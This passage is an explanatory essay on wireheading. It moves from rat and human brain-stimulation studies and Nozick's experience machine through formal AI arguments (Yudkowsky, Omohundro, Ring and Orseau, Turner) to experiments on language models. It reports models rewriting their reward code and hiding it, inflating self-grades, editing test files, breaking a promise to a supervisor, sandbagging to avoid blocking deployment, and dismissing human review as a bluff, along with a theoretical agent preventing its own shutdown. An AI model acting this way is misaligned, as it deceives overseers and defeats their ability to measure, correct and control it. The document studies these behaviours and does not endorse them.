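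Cocaine makes a smaller share of mice compulsive than direct stimulation of dopamine neurons does, closer to 20 percent. Li and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction*, traced part of the difference to serotonin, another chemical messenger, which cocaine also raises. Mutant mice in which cocaine could not raise serotonin were more likely to become compulsive. Mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons were less likely to become compulsive when given a drug that raised serotonin. Raising dopamine alone therefore seems more likely to cause compulsion than a typical drug.

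In these experiments a mouse could press and risk a shock, or not press and get nothing. The results are quite different when the animal can choose another reward. Lenoir and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between an infusion of cocaine and a drink sweetened with saccharin, and 94 percent preferred the drink. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse this preference. Cantin and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, found that even among rats with the heaviest past cocaine use, fewer than 15 percent kept choosing cocaine when they were hungry and could have sugar instead.

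Company can also draw rats away from drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) gave rats with a history of taking methamphetamine or heroin a choice between the drug and time with another rat. The rats strongly preferred the other rat, even if they had met the researchers' criteria for addiction.

These results make the rat in the bare cage look less typical, but they don't settle what would happen with an electrode. Infused cocaine takes some seconds to act, whereas current acts at once, and a delay makes most rewards less attractive. When Rossi and Stutz offered their rats food or water as an alternative to current, half the rats ignored the food or water. That result stands even if nearly all the animals in a drug experiment chose the alternative. The drug experiments do show that animals don't always prefer a reward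 that acts directly on the brain to one that comes through the senses, and that how many animals become compulsive depends heavily on what else is available.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to use the machine, and concluded that things other than our experiences matter to us.

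When Dan Weijers (2014) put a version of this question to students, 84 percent refused to connect. If they pursued only pleasure and believed the description of the machine, they should have accepted. But people may refuse for reasons other than wanting to live in the real world. They may distrust the machine, dislike the idea of a tank, or prefer the life they already have.

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this last possibility by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine, and whether they would like to leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 percent wanted to stay. When he said they were really a rich artist in Monaco, 50 percent did, and when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent did. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought,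 far more of them should have wanted to leave. Familiarity evidently explains a good part of people's usual refusal to enter the machine, though about half the students would still have given up everything they knew for a real life they had been told nothing about.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study*, found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to plug into an experience machine, and even more willing to take a pill that improved their overall functioning.

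A hedonist can still explain the refusals. Perhaps people act on what feels better at the moment of choosing, and the thought of the tank is unpleasant, even if they would enjoy the machine more later. Troland's hedonism of the past offers another explanation, since nobody has yet had any pleasure from such a machine. This lack of experience is also the main difference between these surveys and the experiments with rats and patients. A student who answers Nozick's question is judging the machine from a description, like the planner in the park, while the woman with the thalamic electrode had already pressed her button many times when she asked her family to take it away. A questionnaire can't test whether someone who refuses the machine today would be unable to leave it after a week inside.

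## How wireheading came to look like the expected outcome

### A word from science fiction

"Wirehead" referred to people before anyone applied it to machines. In January 1969, *Galaxy* magazine printed Larry Niven's detective story "The Organleggers", now better known as "Death by Ecstasy". According to Akarinohon's *Death by Ecstasy*, a reference page on the story, the detective's friend Owen Jennison is found dead in a locked apartment in Los Angeles with a device called a droud plugged into the back of his head. He apparently starved to death while the droud stimulated the pleasure center of his brain.

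Niven took the idea from experiments on laboratory rats. WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)* reports that his stories explain wireheads by describing rats that pressed a lever for a pleasant current until they died. In real experiments of this kind, however, some of the rats went on eating.

By 1995, programmers were using "wirehead" in a sense unrelated to reward, to mean a hardware hacker or an expert on local networks. This definition comes from the Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, as reproduced in FOLDOC's *wirehead* (1995). The entry gives science fiction slang for a brain-stimulation addict as the word's probable origin.

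### The "wirehead fallacy"

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for designing AI that helps people, applied the word "wirehead" to machines. Its glossary credits the word to Niven and to Spider Robinson's 1982 novel *Mindkiller*. Yudkowsky defines a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its goal with whatever indicates that it has reached the goal.

Yudkowsky argues against the hedonistic argument in this document. He complains that people often told him that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure and minimize its own pain, because nothing else would be rational. He calls this belief the "wirehead fallacy." He doesn't name the people who held it, but his complaint is good evidence that people were making this argument by 2001.

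He replied that a mind can learn from success and failure without pleasure or pain. Suppose an AI is crossing a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. Because the fall delayed it, the AI can work out which of its habits of attention were responsible and give them lower priority. Pain might produce the same correction in a person, but the AI makes it only because it helps the AI get across rooms.

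Some of Yudkowsky's opponents made a subtler argument, that whichever piece of code registers "goal achieved" will come to matter more to the system than the goal does. Yudkowsky asked why the process would stop there. If a mind can come to care about a counter of its successes instead of the successes, it could just as well come to care about its beliefs about the counter. He added that an AI that foresaw a malfunction increasing its counter would judge that future by its present goals, and so think "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!"

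The point about foresight is sound if the AI already has goals about the world, and Yudkowsky was describing an AI whose programmers give it such goals. A system that starts without such goals and learns from a reward signal may or may not acquire them.

Yudkowsky also discussed a real program that had done something close to wireheading. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, described in 1983, invented rules for making discoveries and scored each rule's worth, up to a maximum of 999. One rule soon had nearly the top score. Lenat's group eventually found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. They stopped this by preventing the rules from changing a small part of the code.

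Eurisko didn't have to enjoy or want high scores for this to happen. A rule that claimed credit received it, and its score rose, much as Thorndike's cats came to pull the loop. The program doesn't seem to have planned far ahead either. Another of its rules was to remove all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and that rule was one of the first Eurisko removed.

Yudkowsky expected Lenat's solution to work only for early systems. He thought a moderately mature AI could recognize tampering with its own goals as a mistake, so he expected wireheading to become less likely as a well-designed AI got smarter.

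### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro presented his paper "The Basic AI Drives" at a workshop in March 2008. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will end up maximizing something. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. A system that could modify itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. A theorem from economics shows that a system without these flaws acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

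Omohundro says some people fear that AI systems will behave like the rats that gave up food and sex to press a pleasure button. He thinks this depends on the utility function. A chess robot might count its wins in a memory register. If its utility function is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing, which Omohundro compares to an alcoholic taking a drink. He says the problem doesn't arise if the utility function is to win actual games. Such a robot would even resist changes to its utility function, because it would win fewer games if it maximized the register's number instead.

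The rats and the alcoholic illustrate this argument but aren't needed for it. Omohundro makes the solution sound too easy, because it works only if an engineer can write down the utility function. An engineer who trains a robot by reward chooses the reward and then has to find out what the robot has learned to aim at. The economic theorem doesn't help with this, because it implies only that a consistent robot acts as if it were maximizing something, and a robot that cares about chess is just as consistent as one that cares about the register.

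### The delusion box

Of these texts, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) makes the strongest case for expecting wireheading. Its agents are variations on AIXI, an idealized agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if nothing limited its intelligence.

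Ring and Orseau add a device they call a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the real observation and passes the result to the agent. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it explores until it is confident enough of this for their argument to hold.

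They consider four agents. The reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it can program the box to report a 1 every time. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Then, per step,

value of using the box ≥ P × 1

value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The second line favors honest work by assuming it earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Even so, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work would earn 0.5 on average, the agent has to be at least 67 percent sure the box exists, and if it would earn 0.9, about 91 percent sure.

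The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the agent would need 10 steps to reach the goal, but only 3 faked observations to appear to have reached it. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent should use the box if the chance of having one is more than 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to show it something monotonous.

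Only the knowledge-seeking agent does what its designers would want. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it can't learn much about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't mention pleasure. Afterward, they write that the reinforcement learning agent's behavior "invites comparison with human drug use", but they note that, unlike a drug user, the agent can fake its reward and still see the rest of the world clearly. They think the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents resemble human drug users more closely because those agents have to replace what they see, although neither has a reward signal.

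In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the world change or delete the agent's program. An agent with a working box can always get full reward, so the only thing it can lose is the program that operates the box. In a simplified case, they find that the best reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. Unlike Niven's wirehead, who starves in his apartment, this agent would make sure that nobody could shut it off.

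*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) observes that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. It calls the delusion box "in a sense" a formalization of wireheading, and traces the name to rats with wires in their pleasure centers. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) specifies that the box closely matches the rat experiment only for reinforcement learning agents, because the other agents have no reward signal to increase.

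Hibbard's solution is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gives his own dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and this is what he cares about. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs. An agent like this gains nothing from the delusion box, which would only make it harder to find out how the dogs were. Hibbard supports this with worked examples rather than a general proof. Designers would also have to describe in advance what counts as a dog, and the description might not match anything in the model the agent learns.

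### The argument in four steps

The argument that machines trained by reward will end up wireheading goes roughly like this:

1. Training by reward makes a learner want reward.
2. What it wants is the signal, not the things that usually cause the signal.
3. A more capable learner finds the shortest route to the signal.
4. So a sufficiently capable learner seizes the signal.

If reward means pleasure, the first two claims seem almost too obvious to need support. Tomasik makes both in an essay on wireheading, writing that organisms are motivated to seek positive reward signals and that drugs and electrodes can fake these signals. Most readers will accept this because they know what it's like to want something pleasant. An article in The Next Web (2021) similarly likens AI systems to drug addicts if they get stuck pursuing reward at the expense of other goals, and then discusses Olds's rats.

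If we don't assume that reward is pleasurable, the claim that training makes a learner want reward becomes a claim about how a learning rule changes a system. The law of effect doesn't imply that claim, and Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing the lever that had earned them pellets even when they no longer wanted the pellets.

The claim that the learner wants only the signal is the old hedonist view that we want food for the sake of pleasure. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a notation that helps here. It separates an inner reward, which the agent never sees, from the observed reward:

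observed reward = d(inner reward)

The function d represents any tampering. If the agent has set its sensor to always report 1, then d gives 1 for every inner reward. An agent has a reason to change d if it wants a high observed reward, but not if it wants a high inner reward. As with the park robot's button, the difference between these two goals shows only when somebody tampers.

Hedonism offers little support for the claim about capability. Olds put the lever in the cage and wired it up, so the rat only had to step on it. A machine would have to discover where its signal comes from and how to reach it. It would also have to judge the attempt worth the risk, since engineers might notice and switch it off. Greater capability would help with all of this, but it would also help a machine whose goal is to put litter in bins avoid anything that might change that goal.

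The conclusion follows if the first three claims are true, the signal is within reach, and the learner wants nothing else more. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent meets these conditions because they define it as a maximizer of observed reward, give it unlimited computing power and provide a delusion box. This is a good way to study such an agent. Everitt and Hutter (2018) wrote that people often criticized reinforcement learning as "inherently unsafe", with wireheading and delusion boxes among the reasons. To apply the delusion box to the training method itself, the critics would need to show that training produces agents of this kind, which Ring and Orseau's definition doesn't do.

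### Turner's objection

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner argued that it is a mistake to treat reward as the target of trained agents, and blamed the mistake partly on the word "reward". The word has pleasant associations in ordinary English, but Turner argued that these are no evidence of what a trained agent will value. To avoid these associations, Turner suggested calling the signal a "cognition-updater". If a robot that has learned to put trash away discovers that pressing a certain button triggers its cognition-updater, it has no obvious reason to press it. As far as the robot can tell, pressing the button would only make it more likely to press it again.

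Wireheading sounds pointless under the new name and enjoyable under the old one, but neither name is evidence about the robot. The new name does show, however, that we need to explain why the robot would want to press the button.

Turner's own account of how wants develop starts with someone who goes for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "my friends are fun" and "the pizza shop is close." Most people don't go out for pizza thinking that it will activate their reward circuitry. If the diner had been thinking that, the reward would have strengthened that thought, and repeated meals might turn them into someone who cares about reward for its own sake.

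Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it will produce agents that want reward. Turner notes that evolution selected for animals that pass on their genes, yet humans don't make this their main aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only goal in a training environment is a red object, agents that want red objects will do as well as agents that want reward.

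Turner accepts that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and expects intelligent agents trained this way to want it too, but less than they want their main goals. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This concedes more than it seems to, because the essay defines a reward-seeking agent by almost the same choice. Turner can reply that pleasure may not be the brain's reward signal, and that one choice about pizza doesn't make someone a reward seeker in general.

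In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the world. In 2025, Turner withdrew one of the main reasons for doubting that trained systems would seek reward. The reasoning had been that a system has not learned about reward early in training, so there are no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, and by the time such thoughts appear, the system will already have other goals. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

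Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, partly because models may have learned from their training data that smart AIs always seek reward, and may come to behave that way. If so, the hedonistic picture could help produce the agents it describes, whether or not the argument for it was good. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such agents spontaneously.

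Another revision concerned the phrase "reward hacking", which since 2016 had covered both scoring well in an unintended way, such as by writing a test's expected answers into the code, and tampering with the reward signal itself, such as by overwriting the score. When the first behavior became common in models, people asked Turner whether the essay had been wrong. Turner drafted an admission that it partly had been, then remembered that the essay was about tampering with the signal.

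### Replies to Turner

One critic replied that Turner had misread a sensible division of labor. Researchers design a reward function to describe what they want, and leave it to an algorithm to find a policy that scores well. If the algorithm didn't do this, they would use a different one. When they say that "the agent maximizes reward", they may mean only that the algorithm finds such a policy. Biologists likewise don't have to believe that rabbits care about genes to say that evolution favors genes that spread. Another critic suggested always specifying whether the target belongs to the learning algorithm or to the policy it produces, since "the agent" could mean either.

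This reply is right about much of the literature, and Turner conceded that he had read "Reward Is Enough" too harshly. But he and the critic also disagreed about a neuroscience paper's claim that animals might aim to maximize their expected future rewards. Turner took "rewards" to mean something like a signal in the brain, which would make this a bold claim about what animals want. The critic took it to mean things like cheese, scored by how much the animal values them, which makes the claim fairly modest. The word "reward" can therefore confuse even specialists when nobody is thinking about pleasure.

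Other critics argued that some agents do aim at reward. The park robot that plans for reward is a clear example. One critic with a background in cognitive neuroscience thought that people aim at reward too, but badly. On this view, people refuse Nozick's experience machine because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs years of predicted bliss, and a more rational planner would make fewer such errors. Like other versions of hedonism, this view can explain any choice. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but doesn't expect the same of a planner that scores its plans with a learned network.

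The reply that seems hardest to answer is that real rewards are full of mistakes. Suppose a supervisor rewards a cleaning robot whenever the lawn looks tidy. A robot that wants a tidy lawn will carry every can to the bin, while a robot that wants reward will push some under the hedge and finish sooner. Whenever the reward departs from the task in training, an agent that understands its situation and aims at reward earns more of it, so training should favor that agent over time.

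Turner's point about red objects still applies, though. A robot that wants the lawn to look tidy would also hide the cans, and so would one that wants to please the supervisor. Only some mistakes would favor a robot that wants the signal over these two robots, such as sometimes giving the reward when the lawn looks messy and the supervisor is annoyed. Such mistakes are probably rarer than the ordinary kind.

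Finally, some researchers said that few experts had made the mistake. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had warned in 2019 that nobody knew how to train an agent that really aims at a specified reward, and Eric Drexler had written the same year that reinforcement learning systems are not the same as reward-seeking agents. But several readers of Turner's 2022 essay said that it had corrected their own misunderstanding, or that they often had to explain the point to others. Turner himself had completed a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning while still believing that trained agents aim at reward.

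### Pleasure or mathematics

Ideas about pleasure could have led people to expect wireheading, since those ideas came before the formal argument for expecting it. Niven's story appeared in 1969, and by 2001 Yudkowsky was tired of hearing that superintelligent machines would live for pleasure. According to the discussion site LessWrong (2020), Yudkowsky gave an early version of the formal argument in a 2005 mailing-list post, where he argued that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. Hutter also discussed the problem in his book on AIXI, published the same year. Ring and Orseau's paper followed in 2011.

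But the formal argument doesn't depend on the earlier one. An agent that maximizes a number and can set that number will set it high, whether people call it a reward or a score. Control engineers could have found the same problem with a thermostat. A device that minimizes the difference between 20 degrees and its thermometer's reading could do so perfectly by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. The goal-seeking agent is even stronger evidence for this explanation, because it deceives itself without having a reward signal that people could mistake for pleasure. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* gives AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as the reason it can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks. "Degeneration" suits an addict better than an agent doing exactly what its formula requires, but the claim would still hold with a different word.

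The two routes also lead to different expectations. People who start from the rats, or from Niven, might expect a wireheading machine to neglect everything else and perhaps ruin itself, making it useless but not very dangerous. Ring and Orseau's agent, however, looks after itself because it counts future rewards as well as present ones. Someone who worries that a machine would seize its reward and then defend it against people is reasoning more like Ring and Orseau than like Niven, even if they use Niven's word "wirehead".

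Psychology may still have influenced the formal models indirectly. AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes, as agents do in reinforcement learning, whose founders described their learner as hedonistic. Hibbard's agents show that other designs were possible. But engineers had their own reasons to treat the quantity being maximized as something a device measures, so the design might well have been the same without Klopf.

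The formal models probably would have led people to expect wireheading from ideal maximizers even if nobody had mentioned pleasure. They explain less well why people expected it from any system trained by reward, since the models assume an agent that already aims at its reward. People could easily have come to expect this by thinking of reward as pleasure, which both trains us and is often what we want. But the word "maximize" could also have led them to expect it. The textbook definition that Turner criticizes describes learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and a reader could mistake this for a claim that the trained system aims at reward, without thinking of pleasure at all.

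## Tests on trained artificial agents

The arguments about wireheading mostly concerned agents that nobody had built. Companies now use reward to train language models on tasks such as writing code that passes automatic tests, and many of these models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can therefore create situations where earning the reward conflicts with doing the task, and see which the model does.

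### Three behaviors that look alike

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and a script scores the function by running ten tests. The model could score well in an unintended way by writing the ten expected answers into the function, which would then pass without sorting anything. It could also edit the script to give every function full marks. That alters the reward mechanism, and it is wireheading if the script supplies the model's reward. A model prefers reward to the task if it would choose full marks with no working function over a working function with no marks. A single act can't establish this preference, because it depends on what the model would do in other circumstances.

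It can be hard to tell whether an agent has scored well by an unintended route or altered the scoring mechanism. If an engineer asks for a faster program and the model makes the timer read zero, we could count the timer as part of the task or part of the scoring. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also points out that people use "reward hacking" both for bad behavior that scored well in training and for cheating on a task described in the prompt. A model can cheat on a user's tests after training has ended, when it has no reward signal left to gain.

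The same act can also have different motives. A model might edit the scoring script because it wants the score, because editing files often got it unstuck during training, or because it thinks the user only cares about passing the tests. Its written reasoning may not reveal which motive it had. Turner gives four possible explanations for a model writing that some step will earn more reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in texts it has read. It may also want reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals, or want reward for its own sake.

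### From flattery to tampering

The best-known early experiment on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. At first it could earn reward through flattery and by agreeing with users' political views, and later by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, which they had not trained it to edit.

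The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In 7 of the 45, it also altered the tests that could have exposed the change. A model that had not been through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner gives the result as 8 in 33,000, probably counting only the trials with a cover-up, since that figure is close to 7.

On either count, the model almost never tampered with its reward, as Turner had predicted. But after learning to flatter people and falsify a checklist, it did occasionally tamper, which is more serious and which nobody had taught it to do. The low rate doesn't measure how much the model cared about reward, because the model may often have failed to notice that the code allowed tampering.

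### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) made the reward much easier to reach. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

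Each run lasted 500 rounds and used a learning rule much like the gradient bandit algorithm, which strengthens whatever came before an above-average reward. When the grade was the reward, the Llama model's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but their measured quality was only about 0.05. With outside scoring, quality was about 0.20.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward didn't depend on the grade. So the models overrated their summaries even without a reward for high grades, and making the grade the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it wasn't.

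Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because it is less clear what counts as a good one. But some of the difference between tasks may simply reflect how low the outside scores were. A model that classifies 80 percent of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time, whereas a model whose summaries score 0.05 can inflate its grades by up to 0.95.

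The models did wirehead, but they gave up nothing by doing so, because once the grade was the reward, a good summary earned no more than a bad one. The learning rule also strengthened whatever summary came before a high grade, much as Skinner thought food strengthened whatever his pigeons were doing when it arrived. A model that had only learned to end with a 1 would produce the same results as a model that wanted reward.

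Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct arithmetic earned no reward in this condition, so it seems more likely that Mistral kept an ability it already had.

### When the user and the reward disagree

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which following the reward means giving up the task. For example, a user asks for an even number, but a note in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The researchers compared the released version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, with two earlier versions, one from early and one from late in the reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable. The released version had also had safety training.

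The late version followed the hint more often than the other two versions, however the researchers worded the instructions. It did so when the note mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when the note mentioned a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever the note contained. It could also decode a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when the researchers had told it in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and that a human would review its reasoning. In some of these cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

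The experiment comes close to offering a choice between the reward and the task, but the late version of the model may have taken the note to be the real instruction. In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not reveal itself so easily, so this one probably just wanted a high score on the current task. One of the researchers replied that the model had not yet been trained to seem well behaved, so it had no reason to think that openly chasing the score would have bad consequences for it. He thought nobody could tell which kind of reward seeker it was.

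OpenAI reported more broadly on such reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). "Metagaming" means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the prompt tells. For example, a model asked to file a safety log might reason about which keywords an automatic grader will look for. Metagaming became more common during o3's capability training, even in tests where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

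Safety training then had uneven effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a test where a high score would stop the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the improvement on the log test came from better motives or from the model no longer writing such thoughts down.

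Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03 percent of assistant turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down and the search flagged. They also come from ordinary requests, whereas the tests deliberately create conflicts about grading.

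Unwritten reasoning may be more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes reports by Anthropic on its own models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward. This is better evidence than a written remark because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior. It still doesn't show whether the model wanted reward or was using the grader as a guide to what people wanted.

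### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes. They changed what the model believed its grader rewards and checked whether its behavior changed to match. Outcome devaluation experiments similarly change how much an animal values its food, then test whether it still presses the lever.

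Researchers instill a belief about what the grader prefers by training a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One set might imply that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy gets documents that imply the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions much more than the second, the model is following the grader.

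The documents need to give graders and users opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume users shared it and write comprehensions to please them. They describe only what graders and users like, so the model has no example of AI behavior to imitate.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, so the method seems better at detecting changes in a model than at measuring how strongly it favors the grader in absolute terms.

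The team then tested four versions of o3 from different points in its capability training, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more strongly on average when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less when those other three conflicted with one another. This suggests that training had specifically increased the grader's influence, although the trend was weaker on some tasks.

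Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish without that tool. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9 percent of the time when they said the reverse. The early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

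The late version broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The fall to 9 percent is more striking, because the model usually kept its promise even though the leadership in that condition supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward.

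Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because models notice that it looks like a test. In one such setup, GPT-5.5 favored the grader over OpenAI's leadership by 19 percentage points and over users by 40. With one added line hinting at a hidden test, it went against the grader by 9 points in the first comparison and 5 in the second.

The new method has limits too. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it thinks any grader or monitor approves of, whether it seeks this approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. This definition is broader than seeking the reward signal. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the models that produced them had been retrained on millions of words of invented text.

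### How far cheating spreads

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used reinforcement learning to train the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then taught the models false beliefs about which Python style graders prefer, which is unrelated to editing test files.

Documents claiming that the grader favored list comprehensions shifted the behavior of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and that of the version that had learned to cheat by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The gpt-oss model had apparently learned something more general than a trick with test files. Kimi may have learned mostly the trick, but the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less influence on a model from another company.

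EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found differences between model families. It used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn cheating from reward unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. When the researchers instead trained models on examples of cheating, the gpt-oss family carried the cheating over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did. Similar training can therefore produce different results depending on the model it starts from.

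### What models have read about reward

A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That text includes accounts of rats that pressed a lever until they collapsed, of Niven's wireheads and of machines that seize their own reward. Unlike Olds's rats, a language model is therefore exposed to descriptions of this behavior before it receives any reward.

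This text could encourage reward-seeking in two ways. It can describe what graders reward, as the invented documents did, though this matters only if the model already acts on such information. It can also describe how AI systems behave, and a model that learns to predict this behavior may then produce it when acting as the assistant.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different text to test how descriptions of AI behavior affect them. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in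 difficult situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

The models then answered questions that each described a situation and offered a good and a bad action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often they chose the bad one. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

| Text about AI in training | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
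|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model behave worse, since removing it from the training data lowered the rate of bad behavior by 14 and 18 percentage points. But the filter also removed plenty of neutral text about AI, so we can't attribute the whole difference to frightening stories. Adding bad stories had only a small effect, perhaps because the web already contains so many, and the effect did not extend to new situations. Adding good stories had by far the largest effect.

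These differences partly survived later training to be helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good stories. But the model trained on extra bad stories also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behavior may make that behavior easier to train away later.

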